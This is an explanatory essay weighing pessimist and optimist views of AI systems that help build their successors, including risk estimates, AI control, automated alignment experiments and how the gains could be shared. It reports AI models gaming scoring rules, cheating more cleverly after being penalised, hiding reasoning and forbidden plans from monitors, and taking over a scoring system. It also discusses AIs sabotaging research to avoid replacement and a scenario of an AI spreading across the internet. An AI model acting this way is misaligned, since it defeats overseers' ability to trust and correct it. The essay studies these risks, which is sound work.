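### How a flaw passes from one generation to the next

An AI system that helps build its successor may write training problems, grade answers and choose which experiments to run. If it gives good grades to wrong answers that look right, the successor learns to produce answers that look right, and may be even easier to fool when it grades the next model's work. This can happen without any system planning it. A small example is the coding system whose later versions inherited an instruction to skip security checks, although that flaw was a bad habit rather than an aim.

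Mowshowitz, summarising a forecast by the AI Futures Project, writes that AI researchers able to do every part of the work would probably produce results that became "increasingly misaligned through cycles of development". A small risk in each cycle can add up. If each generation keeps the intended aims with probability 0.99, and a lost aim never comes back, the chance that they survive fifty generations is

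0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

At one new model every six weeks, fifty generations take almost six years. At one a week, they take less than a year.

The 0.99 is invented, and the calculation also assumes that the generations are independent, which they probably aren't. A company tends to use similar training methods each time, so if its methods work once they are likely to work again. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that the methods are sound for all fifty generations and a 1% chance that they fail, so the aims survive with probability 0.99 rather than 0.61. Dependence can also make things worse, if a slightly flawed model is more likely than a sound one to produce a badly flawed successor.

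People can also find errors and repair them. Let P_n be the chance that generation n has the intended aims, and let c be the chance that developers repair a flawed line when they build the next generation. Then

P_(n+1) = 0.99 × P_n + c × (1 − P_n).

| Chance of repair in each generation (c) | Chance that generation 50 has the intended aims |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
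| 0.1 for 25 generations, then 0 | 0.71 |

Even a one-in-ten chance of repair greatly reduces the risk, so an argument based on accumulating errors is weak if people can still correct them. Pessimists care so much about evaluation because, as the last row shows, if repair stops working halfway through, the risk builds up again and nothing brings it down.

### What it takes to repair a flaw

To repair a flaw, someone has to notice it and trace it to its cause. They also need a sound earlier model to return to. They have to replace the data and code that the flawed model produced, or the flaw may come back, and the company must be willing to give up whatever progress depended on the flawed model.

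Correcting the visible behaviour isn't enough. According to the summary of Christiano's lectures, when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and none of the available fixes is dependable yet. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on an alternative, and BetaKit reports that he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

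A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. In *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as better behaved in everyday use than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but substantially harder to monitor. He thinks Astra can still be monitored, but that it avoids cheating where it expects to be caught and can disguise its reasoning when it expects people to object. Its better behaviour may be a real improvement, or it may partly reflect a better ability to tell when it is being watched. This supports the third premise, but one pair of models is weak evidence of a trend.

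Going back to an earlier model also takes time, and Christiano doubts that companies would have it. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it, the system or the techniques behind it might well be leaked or stolen. Whoever got hold of it might not wait for flaws to be fixed. A company can therefore find a flaw in time and still be afraid to stop, and better evaluation wouldn't solve that without better security.

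### Whether an AI would want a successor

Salib accepts much of the pessimists' case and uses it to argue that an AI able to improve itself might have good reason not to. If a more capable AI with different aims is dangerous to people, it is also dangerous to the less capable AI that built it. Salib speaks of an AI's "fears" and "reasons" but means only that a system able to pursue goals over many steps would act as if it had them.

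His example is an AI that developers reward for making paper clips. It comes to value bending metal into clips, then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It is better at earning the reward, but it fails by the first system's aim, and it will use up metal and might destroy its maker to get more. Copying the reward exactly doesn't prevent this, because the aims that matter formed during training. They are spread over the billions of numbers inside the model, called its parameters, and the first system can't find them there any more easily than people can.

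Salib then considers three abilities an AI might gain: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and giving its successors the right aims (alignment). It could gain them in any of six orders. If it learns to align its successors before it recognises the danger, it has no reason to pause. If it recognises the danger first, it should stop improving itself until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He also argues that AI systems could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can.

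Salib wrote in May 2024 about an AI that decides for itself whether to improve, but companies now mostly make that decision and tell their models to do the work. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated all kinds. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it and so posed no threat to it, which makes the experiment a limited test of Salib's argument. Still, Anthropic's models already help to build more capable ones, and progress at the company has sped up rather than levelled off.

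A refusal would also be less comforting than it sounds, because an AI that quietly did poor research to avoid being replaced would be pursuing an aim its developers didn't intend, which is the first premise. Salib's argument does improve the second premise, though. If AI systems find alignment as hard as people do, a flawed model won't pass on its aims faithfully and its successor may end up with different ones, so "inheritance" is a slightly misleading word. But people need the successor to have the aims they intended, so it matters little to them whether it has its maker's wrong aims or new ones.

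### Why approval by people may not help

A company might try to prevent all this by requiring a person to approve each step. Conitzer doubts that this would be enough, and compares it to a judge deciding whether to release someone on bail. An AI system that the judge can't inspect labels the person "high-risk", and the question is whether the judge would ever go against it. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar question, Conitzer argues, people will find it hard to resist a superhuman AI that recommends an even more capable one.

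He offers the judge as an illustration and cites no study of how often judges defer. But the example shows why experience may not protect an approver. A judge who releases someone against the system's advice can expect blame if that person causes harm, but a judge who follows the advice and keeps the person in jail will never find out whether they would have caused any. An engineer who approves an AI's proposal can be in a similar position, because she doesn't see how the rejected alternatives would have turned out.

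How much people could understand depends on what self-improvement leads to. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group whose task was to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense. The members filled a spreadsheet with suggestions, from fixing weaknesses in computer security to understanding in depth how to align advanced AI with what is good for the world. One condition was that the AI must not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes. Conitzer thinks the answers varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels:

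| Level | What the AI does | What people can still understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily than today, but stays mostly in the digital world | Its reasoning is still in familiar terms |
| Second | Acts directly in the physical world, for example by running robot factories | Its reasoning is still in terms people can follow |
| Third | Understands the world through concepts that people don't have | People see the world change but can't grasp what is happening |

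People's approval could be meaningful at the first two levels if they had enough time and help, but not at the third, even if the AI sincerely tried to find out what they thought. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog has views on whether to eat before going to the park, but they don't help the family decide where to move.

Conitzer isn't sure that people can eventually understand everything, as some believe. He imagines an alien that can predict the result of any experiment in ordinary mechanics, yet has so little feel for the subject that it could never think of the wheel. Similarly, people might be able to check an AI's individual predictions without seeing what those predictions make possible. Nobody knows whether self-improvement would reach the third level, and Conitzer knows of no one who has given the question much thought.

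If people can't understand the research, AI might align its successors for them. Conitzer would welcome some help from AI, but regards fully automating alignment research as close to a contradiction. Building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did, so they would have to get it right without knowing what problems it would face. He also notes that in the past two years, leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure that researchers had not clearly foreseen. People could respond because they were still involved, which is a good reason to stay involved even when human approval catches only some of the problems.

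### When correction fails for good

Mowshowitz uses "point of no return" for the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. It could come well before anyone sees that AI is in charge. Christiano defines a takeover more concretely, as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the important decisions, and anyone who tries to stop them is as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

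Writers don't always say which kind of loss of control they mean. After METR's study of Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. The OpenAI researcher roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others use them for something much milder. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the computer scientist David Krueger and his co-authors, describes a slower loss, in which economies and governments come to need people less and so respond to them less. Sienicki and Sienicki treat lost influence as permanent only once people have no realistic way to restore it.

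El Diario de Sonora reports that Christiano fears a faster route, in which an AI takes control of a company, spreads over the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, growing stronger at each stage. Mowshowitz suspects that many people don't believe an incident like the July breach could escalate this way. He finds it plausible, but says it could end better if the AI stopped after getting its reward, if it decided the attempt was too risky, or if people noticed while they could still undo the damage.

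Dean Ball objects that intelligence alone doesn't give anyone power. Power also depends on many practical steps and on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing things and rarely write down. An AI that knew all of published chemistry would still have to get a factory running, despite late deliveries and machines that don't behave as their manuals describe. Anthropic made a related point in a passage that Conitzer quotes: "More intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". If Ball is right, even a very capable AI would need time to become powerful, and people could use that time to stop it.

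This is a good reason to doubt that AI will take over the physical world within months of surpassing people at research. It is a less complete answer to the pessimists, because an AI could get tacit knowledge by hiring, persuading or deceiving the people who have it. The AI might not even need to do that if companies were already asking it to run their factories. Christiano also expects large numbers of AI systems to help. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that, if recent progress continues, there could be billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best people at everything. Many systems can gain practical experience at once, although they can't shorten a ten-year drug trial.

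Ball's objection also applies least where the pessimists' argument begins, on a developer's own computers. AI agents already have a lot of practice in that setting, and losing control there requires few physical steps. The July agents took over the system that scored them without building anything. Ball's objection therefore implies that people have more time before the fourth premise comes true for the world as a whole, but that time is useful only if they know that something has gone wrong.

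### How likely Christiano thinks it is

Christiano's numbers have attracted a lot of attention, and they look inconsistent until one sees what each refers to.

| Date (2026) | Outcome | Condition | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | None reported | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | None reported | 15% |
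| November | AI takeover | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| November | AI takeover | Governments and companies respond realistically | "exceptionally high", with no number |
| November | Loss of control within one year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November | Superintelligence within one year | No slowdown | About one in three |

The September figures come from Gizmodo, as cited in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The others come from the lectures and the interview. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026) also quotes him as giving "maybe 20%" for a broader outcome, in which misaligned AI prevents people from living normally within a year. That outcome includes disruption short of a takeover, so its probability should be higher than his estimate for loss of control.

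In a written statement in September, Christiano made a conditional version of the argument. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Someone who expects slow progress could accept this claim, because it doesn't depend on a date. Christiano is much less certain about timing. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* reports that he thought full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years.

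By November he was more worried. He told his audience that he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two in three, up from one in two a couple of months earlier, though he had little confidence in the data. His main reasons were AI's results in mathematics and METR's study of Anthropic. Both are evidence about speed, but they provide little evidence about whether a very capable system would have bad aims or whether people could correct it, so the rise in his estimate depends on what he already believed about those premises.

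Christiano says that there is no model or set of past cases for calculating the risk, and that any number is a subjective opinion. Nobody can check a one-off probability like this against a track record, as they can with a weather forecaster's predictions. His numbers still show how seriously a well-placed researcher takes the danger. He sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, although he speaks only for himself.

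### Whether the danger would make developers stop

A developer that accepted these estimates would have a selfish reason for caution, because it would suffer from a loss of control along with everyone else. Conitzer uses a simple game to work out when that reason is strong enough. In the game, two developers each decide whether to start a process of self-improvement. A developer that starts one gains 1, and each process that starts does expected damage r to both developers.

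If the damage adds up, starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − r, whatever its rival does. The outcome depends on r:

- Below 0.5, both start and both are better off.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both start, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the well-known Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Above 1, neither starts, because a developer would hurt itself more than it gained.

However, self-improving AI may either always end in disaster or never do so, with nobody knowing which. In that case, a second process adds no danger to the first. With r = 1.5, both developers get 0 if neither starts and −0.5 if both do. But a developer that holds back while its rival goes ahead gets −1.5, because it suffers the same expected damage without getting the benefit.

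Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would give up candles if they lived there alone, but if the other is going to light candles anyway, they might as well enjoy their own. He suggests that the neighbours could drift into this by habit, if they had always burned tiny candles safely and then one day the shops sold only large ones. Similarly, a developer can believe that the risk is far too high and still go ahead if it expects its rival to do the same.

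## The optimist case that humans can keep setting the goals

Pessimists think that people lose control of AI development once they can no longer follow the work. Optimists reply that people don't have to follow it, provided that four premises are true:

1. People choose what the AI works on.
2. People define what counts as success, and the AI can't change the definition.
3. People can tell whether a result is what they wanted.
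4. People decide which results to keep, and the developer uses no others.

If all four are true, people direct AI development no matter how little of it they do themselves. People choose the goal and judge the result, and AI can do everything in between at any speed, so progress doesn't have to be slow. People still need to understand the result, but not each step that led to it.

Premise 3 is the hardest to secure because it depends on how well people can judge, and a company can't improve their judgment by deciding who has permission to do what. Those decisions can do much to secure the other three premises.

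### How people direct AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which language models write and rewrite programs to get a higher score. It suits the optimists' argument because it separates setting the goal from pursuing it. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a user has to supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function, which is code that scores every program the system produces. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function.

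One problem that people have given it is the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The work divides like this:

- A person chooses the problem, say in 11 dimensions.
- A person writes the scoring rule. If every sphere has radius 1 and the central one sits at the origin, an outer sphere touches it when its centre is at distance 2. Two outer spheres don't overlap if their centres are at least 2 apart. A simple rule for a list of n centres is therefore: score n if |x_i| = 2 for every centre and |x_i − x_j| ≥ 2 for every pair, and score 0 otherwise.
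- AlphaEvolve searches. Language models make altered copies of the program, the rule scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round.
- People get an arrangement that they can check and study.

AlphaEvolve found a record arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs of spheres almost instantly, so nobody has to read the program that found the arrangement.

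People also learn from the results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. They usually had it write programs that search for a mathematical object. These programs are hard to interpret, but mathematicians can still study the object, and two of AlphaEvolve's constructions led Terence Tao, a member of the team, to write new papers. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Tao says such tools improve mathematicians' intuition because they can quickly test a conjecture for counterexamples.

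AlphaEvolve has also helped to improve the models it runs on, a small case of weak recursion. It sped up one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%, so that operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, which had to pass tests that the circuit still worked correctly. A year later, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its chips, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called one resulting circuit "counterintuitive yet efficient". Engineers can safely use a circuit they would never have thought of if they can state exactly what it must compute and verify that it does.

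### When the score rises but the aim is missed

A system can satisfy a scoring rule without achieving what the rule's author wanted. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and found that this happened often. One program defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In the sphere problem, a program like that might report 1,000 spheres while supplying only 500. Another mathematician said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". AlphaEvolve didn't alter the scoring rule in these cases, so premise 2 held, but the rule's author hadn't foreseen everything that would score well.

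Optimists can reply that people set goals by trial and error. The mathematicians ran short experiments, looked at the results, closed the loopholes and started again. One of them wanted to slice a set of edges with as few flat cuts as possible. The score counted only complete solutions, so it didn't show whether the search was getting closer. The mathematician considered giving partial credit, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The AlphaEvolve team suggested partial credit with a heavy penalty for each missed edge. Setting the goal took expertise, and the mathematician understood the goal better after seeing the system fail.

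An AI "critique agent" also helped by checking the setup for known loopholes before each long run. It caught many of the common ones, but new ones still appeared during the runs.

This reply is convincing for mathematics, where a failed attempt wastes some computing time and the researcher can look at a picture of the result. It is less convincing for a goal such as "make the next model honest", because there is no simple object to inspect. If people accept a model that only appears honest, that model may help build its successor before anyone notices. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve sometimes does poorly on problems that have no smooth score to optimize.

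### Who directs the work as AI does more of it

Ball applies the goal-setting argument to the AI companies. METR's finding about Anthropic covers "well-specified tasks", and Ball asks in Hyperdimensional who specifies them. He suspects that people very often do, and he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. He also writes that AI's contribution to its own improvement is "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal". If he is right, the people who approve the budget can also use it to steer or stop the work.

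Ball's question is a good one, but METR's phrase "well-specified" doesn't answer it. The phrase describes the tests METR used to measure progress, and a person can write a test without directing the research that raises scores on it. METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people is better support for Ball. The lack of evidence for strong recursion is less reassuring, because Anthropic withheld most of what METR found most informative.

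Ball describes the present, whereas the computer scientist Jeff Clune expects people's role to change from researcher to team lead to overseer. Clune helped create The AI Scientist, one of several systems that Bäuerle and colleagues describe as attempting to automate research, from reading the literature to writing the paper. A team lead who gets a surprising result can question the people who produced it, repeat the experiment and change the plan. An overseer sees less of the work and has to decide whether to trust the results.

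Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a similar shift in alignment research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. In the early stage, people set the targets and assess the evidence as a whole. In the later stage, AI also proposes new research directions and new measures of success, and people act like a funding body that assesses its grantees' work. A funding body has real power because it can refuse the next grant. But premise 2 is in doubt if AI also writes the criteria for judging its own work.

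Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster make the boldest claim for human involvement. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that developers should build AI to do research with people, because this would be both faster and safer than AI improving itself alone.

Weston and Foerster think research would go faster with people and AI working together, because AI can't yet do all of AI research and the two are currently good at different things. Developers made AI much better at coding by working specifically on coding, and Weston and Foerster think developers could do the same for skills such as defining a problem or designing an experiment together with a person. They also think collaboration would be safer, because people can correct the direction at every step. An AI left to "solve AI" by itself might adopt a version of that goal that ignores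 human needs.

Weston and Foerster offer no experiment to show that joint research is faster. They also expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions" and eventually to be able to improve itself. As people have less to add, the argument that joint research is faster will weaken, although the argument that it is safer may not. Developers will then have to choose between speed and safety, and competition may push them towards speed.

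### Using AI to evaluate AI

All of these views require people to judge work that AI may do better than they can. AI could help them in several ways:

- Critiques. One model points out possible flaws in another's work, and a person checks each of them. In a version called debate, two models argue against each other, so that the person may need to judge only the point on which the dispute turns.
- AI reviewers. A model reads all of the work and blocks or flags anything suspicious.
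- Weak-to-strong supervision. A less capable model trains a more capable one, which ideally ends up better than its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI that surpasses them.

Anthropic has tested whether AI can do some of this research itself. In both experiments, Claude agents proposed methods, wrote the code, trained models and analysed the results, while people set the problem and decided how to score it.

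### The first experiment: learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. The weak teacher and the strong student were two small, openly available models, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

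PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents put in far more hours, were free to invent new methods, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment, that the unlimited scoring effectively let the agents tune their methods on the test.

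The agents' best method carried over to other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. The method improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They tried only one method, in a simple form, and suspect that they applied it poorly. But they concluded that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

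The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the student pick that answer without consulting the teacher. Others changed a single answer, resubmitted, and worked out from the new score which answer was correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, though Anthropic detected them and disqualified the results. The same problem arose with AlphaEvolve, but here experts had tried hard to protect the scoring rule.

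The most encouraging finding for optimists is that the researchers could still understand the agents' ideas, and verified them in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them. Wen and colleagues don't expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results, so they suggest also training the agents to produce work that people can follow.

### The second experiment: ten alignment failures

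*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on agents given a broader job. For each of ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and invented facts, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for a way to train a small model out of it.

The researchers tried to stop agents from raising the score without fixing the failure. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, where an ordinary average would give it 60%. They also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, and kept one further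 benchmark hidden from the agents.

The agents reduced all ten failures, and for each one their top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the untrained model in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours proposing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck.

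They also gave 30 groups of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 other groups choose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the results. This counts against Weston and Foerster's claim that joint research is faster, at least for problems with a clear score, but it isn't decisive because all the agents first read the existing literature, which is full of human ideas. In the April experiment, the agents did better when people gave each of them a different, vague starting point. Both results are compatible with the goal-setting argument, which requires people to choose the aim but not the method.

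In a test closer to real self-improvement, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment test covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is more promising than April's failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4, but the two models were close in ability, and the early version had already had some alignment training. It provides little evidence about whether people could supervise a model far more capable than they are.

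### When the reviewer shares the worker's faults

People defined success in the August experiment, but AI did much of the checking:

| Job | Who did it |
| --- | --- |
| Choose the failures and benchmarks | People |
| Propose methods, write code, train models | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Approve the code before it ran | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Confirm suspected cheating afterwards | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Choose the methods for the final tests | People, using the hidden benchmark |

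The checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. The true rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 was both the agent and the checker, and it may use and then approve a trick that it doesn't recognise as cheating.

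Bowkis and colleagues think shared faults are a general problem for AI-assisted evaluation. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption, and that assumption hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, and a hundred more studies of the same kind won't bring it below that. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training and all their parameters.

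Developers can use models from different companies as reviewers, though these may have learned from much of the same data. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement are a better safeguard. In the August experiment, the computer's operating system kept the agents away from the hidden benchmark, and that barrier works equally well however similar the agents and their reviewer are. Such barriers can protect a test from tampering, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right test.

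### When nobody can tell whether the goal was reached

Someone who asks for a safe model but can't tell whether she got one has very little control over its safety. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark in *Human Compatible* that researchers were "only just beginning" to learn how to analyse what even simple decision-making systems are really pursuing. Russell's book is several years old, but the newer experiments avoid the problem more than they solve it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only stand-ins for a model's behaviour in real use, and that agents can't work on failures that nobody has written a benchmark for.

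Bowkis and colleagues explain why this may get worse. Much of alignment research consists of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is often wrong. One example is deciding whether an honesty test reveals anything about how a model will behave in a new situation. If developers train AI on such tasks by rewarding answers that people approve of, the remaining errors will be the ones people don't notice. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent setting up a test might choose a file name that lets the model being tested recognise the test.

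Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers won't always get a second chance, because a developer may already be using a dangerous model by the time anyone finds the mistake.

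Breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does, could help. But experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no satisfactory way to combine the answers when their errors are related.

Optimists only need people with AI's help to judge well enough, and researchers can test this before much depends on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can mark, and seeing which kinds of AI assistance bring the non-experts closer to the right answers. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a body of research and another try to find them with AI's help. Good results would strengthen premise 3 considerably, although nobody could mark the answers in the same way once AI had surpassed the best experts.

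### Signs that goal-setting has become nominal

People could go on choosing goals in name after their choices had stopped mattering. Several kinds of evidence would reveal this:

- People accept nearly every goal and scoring rule that AI proposes, including bad ones.
- They can't describe in advance a result that would make them reject a model.
- Scores keep rising on the measures that AI works towards, but not on tests that people wrote and kept hidden.
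- A model that people reject goes on helping to build its successor.
- The people responsible for a goal can't explain, without AI's help, why the result meets it. Comprehension audits could test this.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that human approval means little, because the AI might be making good proposals. A company could test its reviewers by planting flawed proposals. If reviewers can catch at least half of them, the chance that they miss ten in a row is at most 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Ten misses in a row would therefore be strong evidence that their approval meant little.

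By most of these standards, people were still really setting the goals in Anthropic's two experiments. They wrote the scoring rules, disqualified results that broke them, and understood the methods that won. But the experiments don't show how Anthropic or any other company chooses goals for its most capable models. They also relied on people to choose the tests, and AI may soon be able to do that too. METR's staff already rate the newest models' attempts to design evaluations as borderline acceptable. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once AI writes both the tests and the solutions, a hidden flaw in one test could affect all the research that relies on it.

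## The optimist case that the gains can be shared

If people can still choose what AI works on, they may also be able to choose who benefits from it. Optimists expect self-improving AI to bring better medicine, faster science and higher incomes, and they think people who keep political control can decide who receives these gains. Their case depends on three claims: the gains will be large, governments have workable ways to distribute them, and governments will actually do so. Economists have mostly studied the second claim, while pessimists raise more objections to the third.

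### How large the gains could be

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI could bring very fast growth if it can do most cognitive work far better than people. He thinks its biggest humanitarian benefits will probably come from medicine, and expects more new drugs, more effective drugs, and the first successful treatments for some diseases. But a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. Amodei warns that AI will overload the approval process unless regulators reform it, for instance by accepting computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests.

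In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding. In their model, what happens next depends on whether production still needs people:

- If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks hold back growth. Workers who can do them become scarce and well paid, so wages keep a large share of all income.
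- If AI can do every essential task, growth speeds up until computers and robots are the main shortage. AI software is easy to copy, so nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the machines, and the share going to wages falls towards zero.

Sharing the gains is most urgent in the second case, because most people now get their income from work and own little capital. Amodei fears an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

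### Taxing AI and capital

Suppose machines do all the work, and the government taxes income from capital at a rate τ and pays out the revenue equally to everyone. A person who owns k times the average amount of capital then has an income, relative to the average, of

(1 − τ)k + τ.

If the revenue from a 40% tax is divided equally, someone who owns nothing gets 40% of the average income, and someone who owns ten times the average gets 6.4 times the average income instead of ten. This regular, unconditional payment to everyone is called a universal basic income. No country has a permanent one, but Growiec and colleagues report that trials have mostly found little effect on how much people work.

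The formula leaves out how owners might respond to the tax. They could invest less or move their capital abroad, so Growiec and colleagues think high capital taxes would often need international cooperation. A basic income also has to rise with the economy. If it stays fixed in dollars while average income triples, it falls to a third of its original value relative to that average, and owners have a reason to lobby against raising it.

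The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose taxing different things at different stages. They would rely on consumption taxes while wages shrink but people still do most of the consuming, because taxing the ordinary return on investment discourages investment. A constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages plus a one-off tax at that same rate on existing wealth. If t is 25%, someone with $100 can buy only $80 worth of goods, whether the money came from a job or an inheritance. The tax therefore still raises revenue after wages have mostly gone. A "token tax" on the text and images that AI produces could be part of this consumption tax if only final customers paid it.

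In a later stage, AI systems might own most capital and use most of what it produces for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing this capital to harvesting from a growing tree. Suppose that AI-owned capital of 100 grows to 120 in a year. A 4% tax collects 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow, while a 50% tax collects 60 and leaves only 60. If growth continues at the same rate, the lower tax brings in more each year from the fifth year on. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4% a year. Under another standard assumption about how people value future consumption, it is about 11%.

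Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to stop mattering in the long run, because once hardware is the main shortage, hardware will earn nearly all the income and software very little. Korinek and Lockwood would be more reluctant to tax hardware, since a tax on computers raises the cost of producing anything with AI. But both groups expect taxes on wages, which pay for much of modern government, to become less useful.

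Governments have started taxing AI on a small scale. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They also point out that Congress can pass major tax laws by a simple majority, so an AI tax may be easier to pass than other AI regulation.

### What a public stake would pay

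A government can also take shares in AI companies, so that the public's income rises with the companies' value. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make leading AI companies hand over 50% of their stock in a one-time tax. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, the bill would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue and create a fund worth about $7 trillion. OpenAI has proposed a much smaller transfer. The Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its equity to start a public fund but had not agreed on final terms with the White House.

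If a fund worth F pays out a fraction y of its value each year to N people, each person receives

F × y / N.

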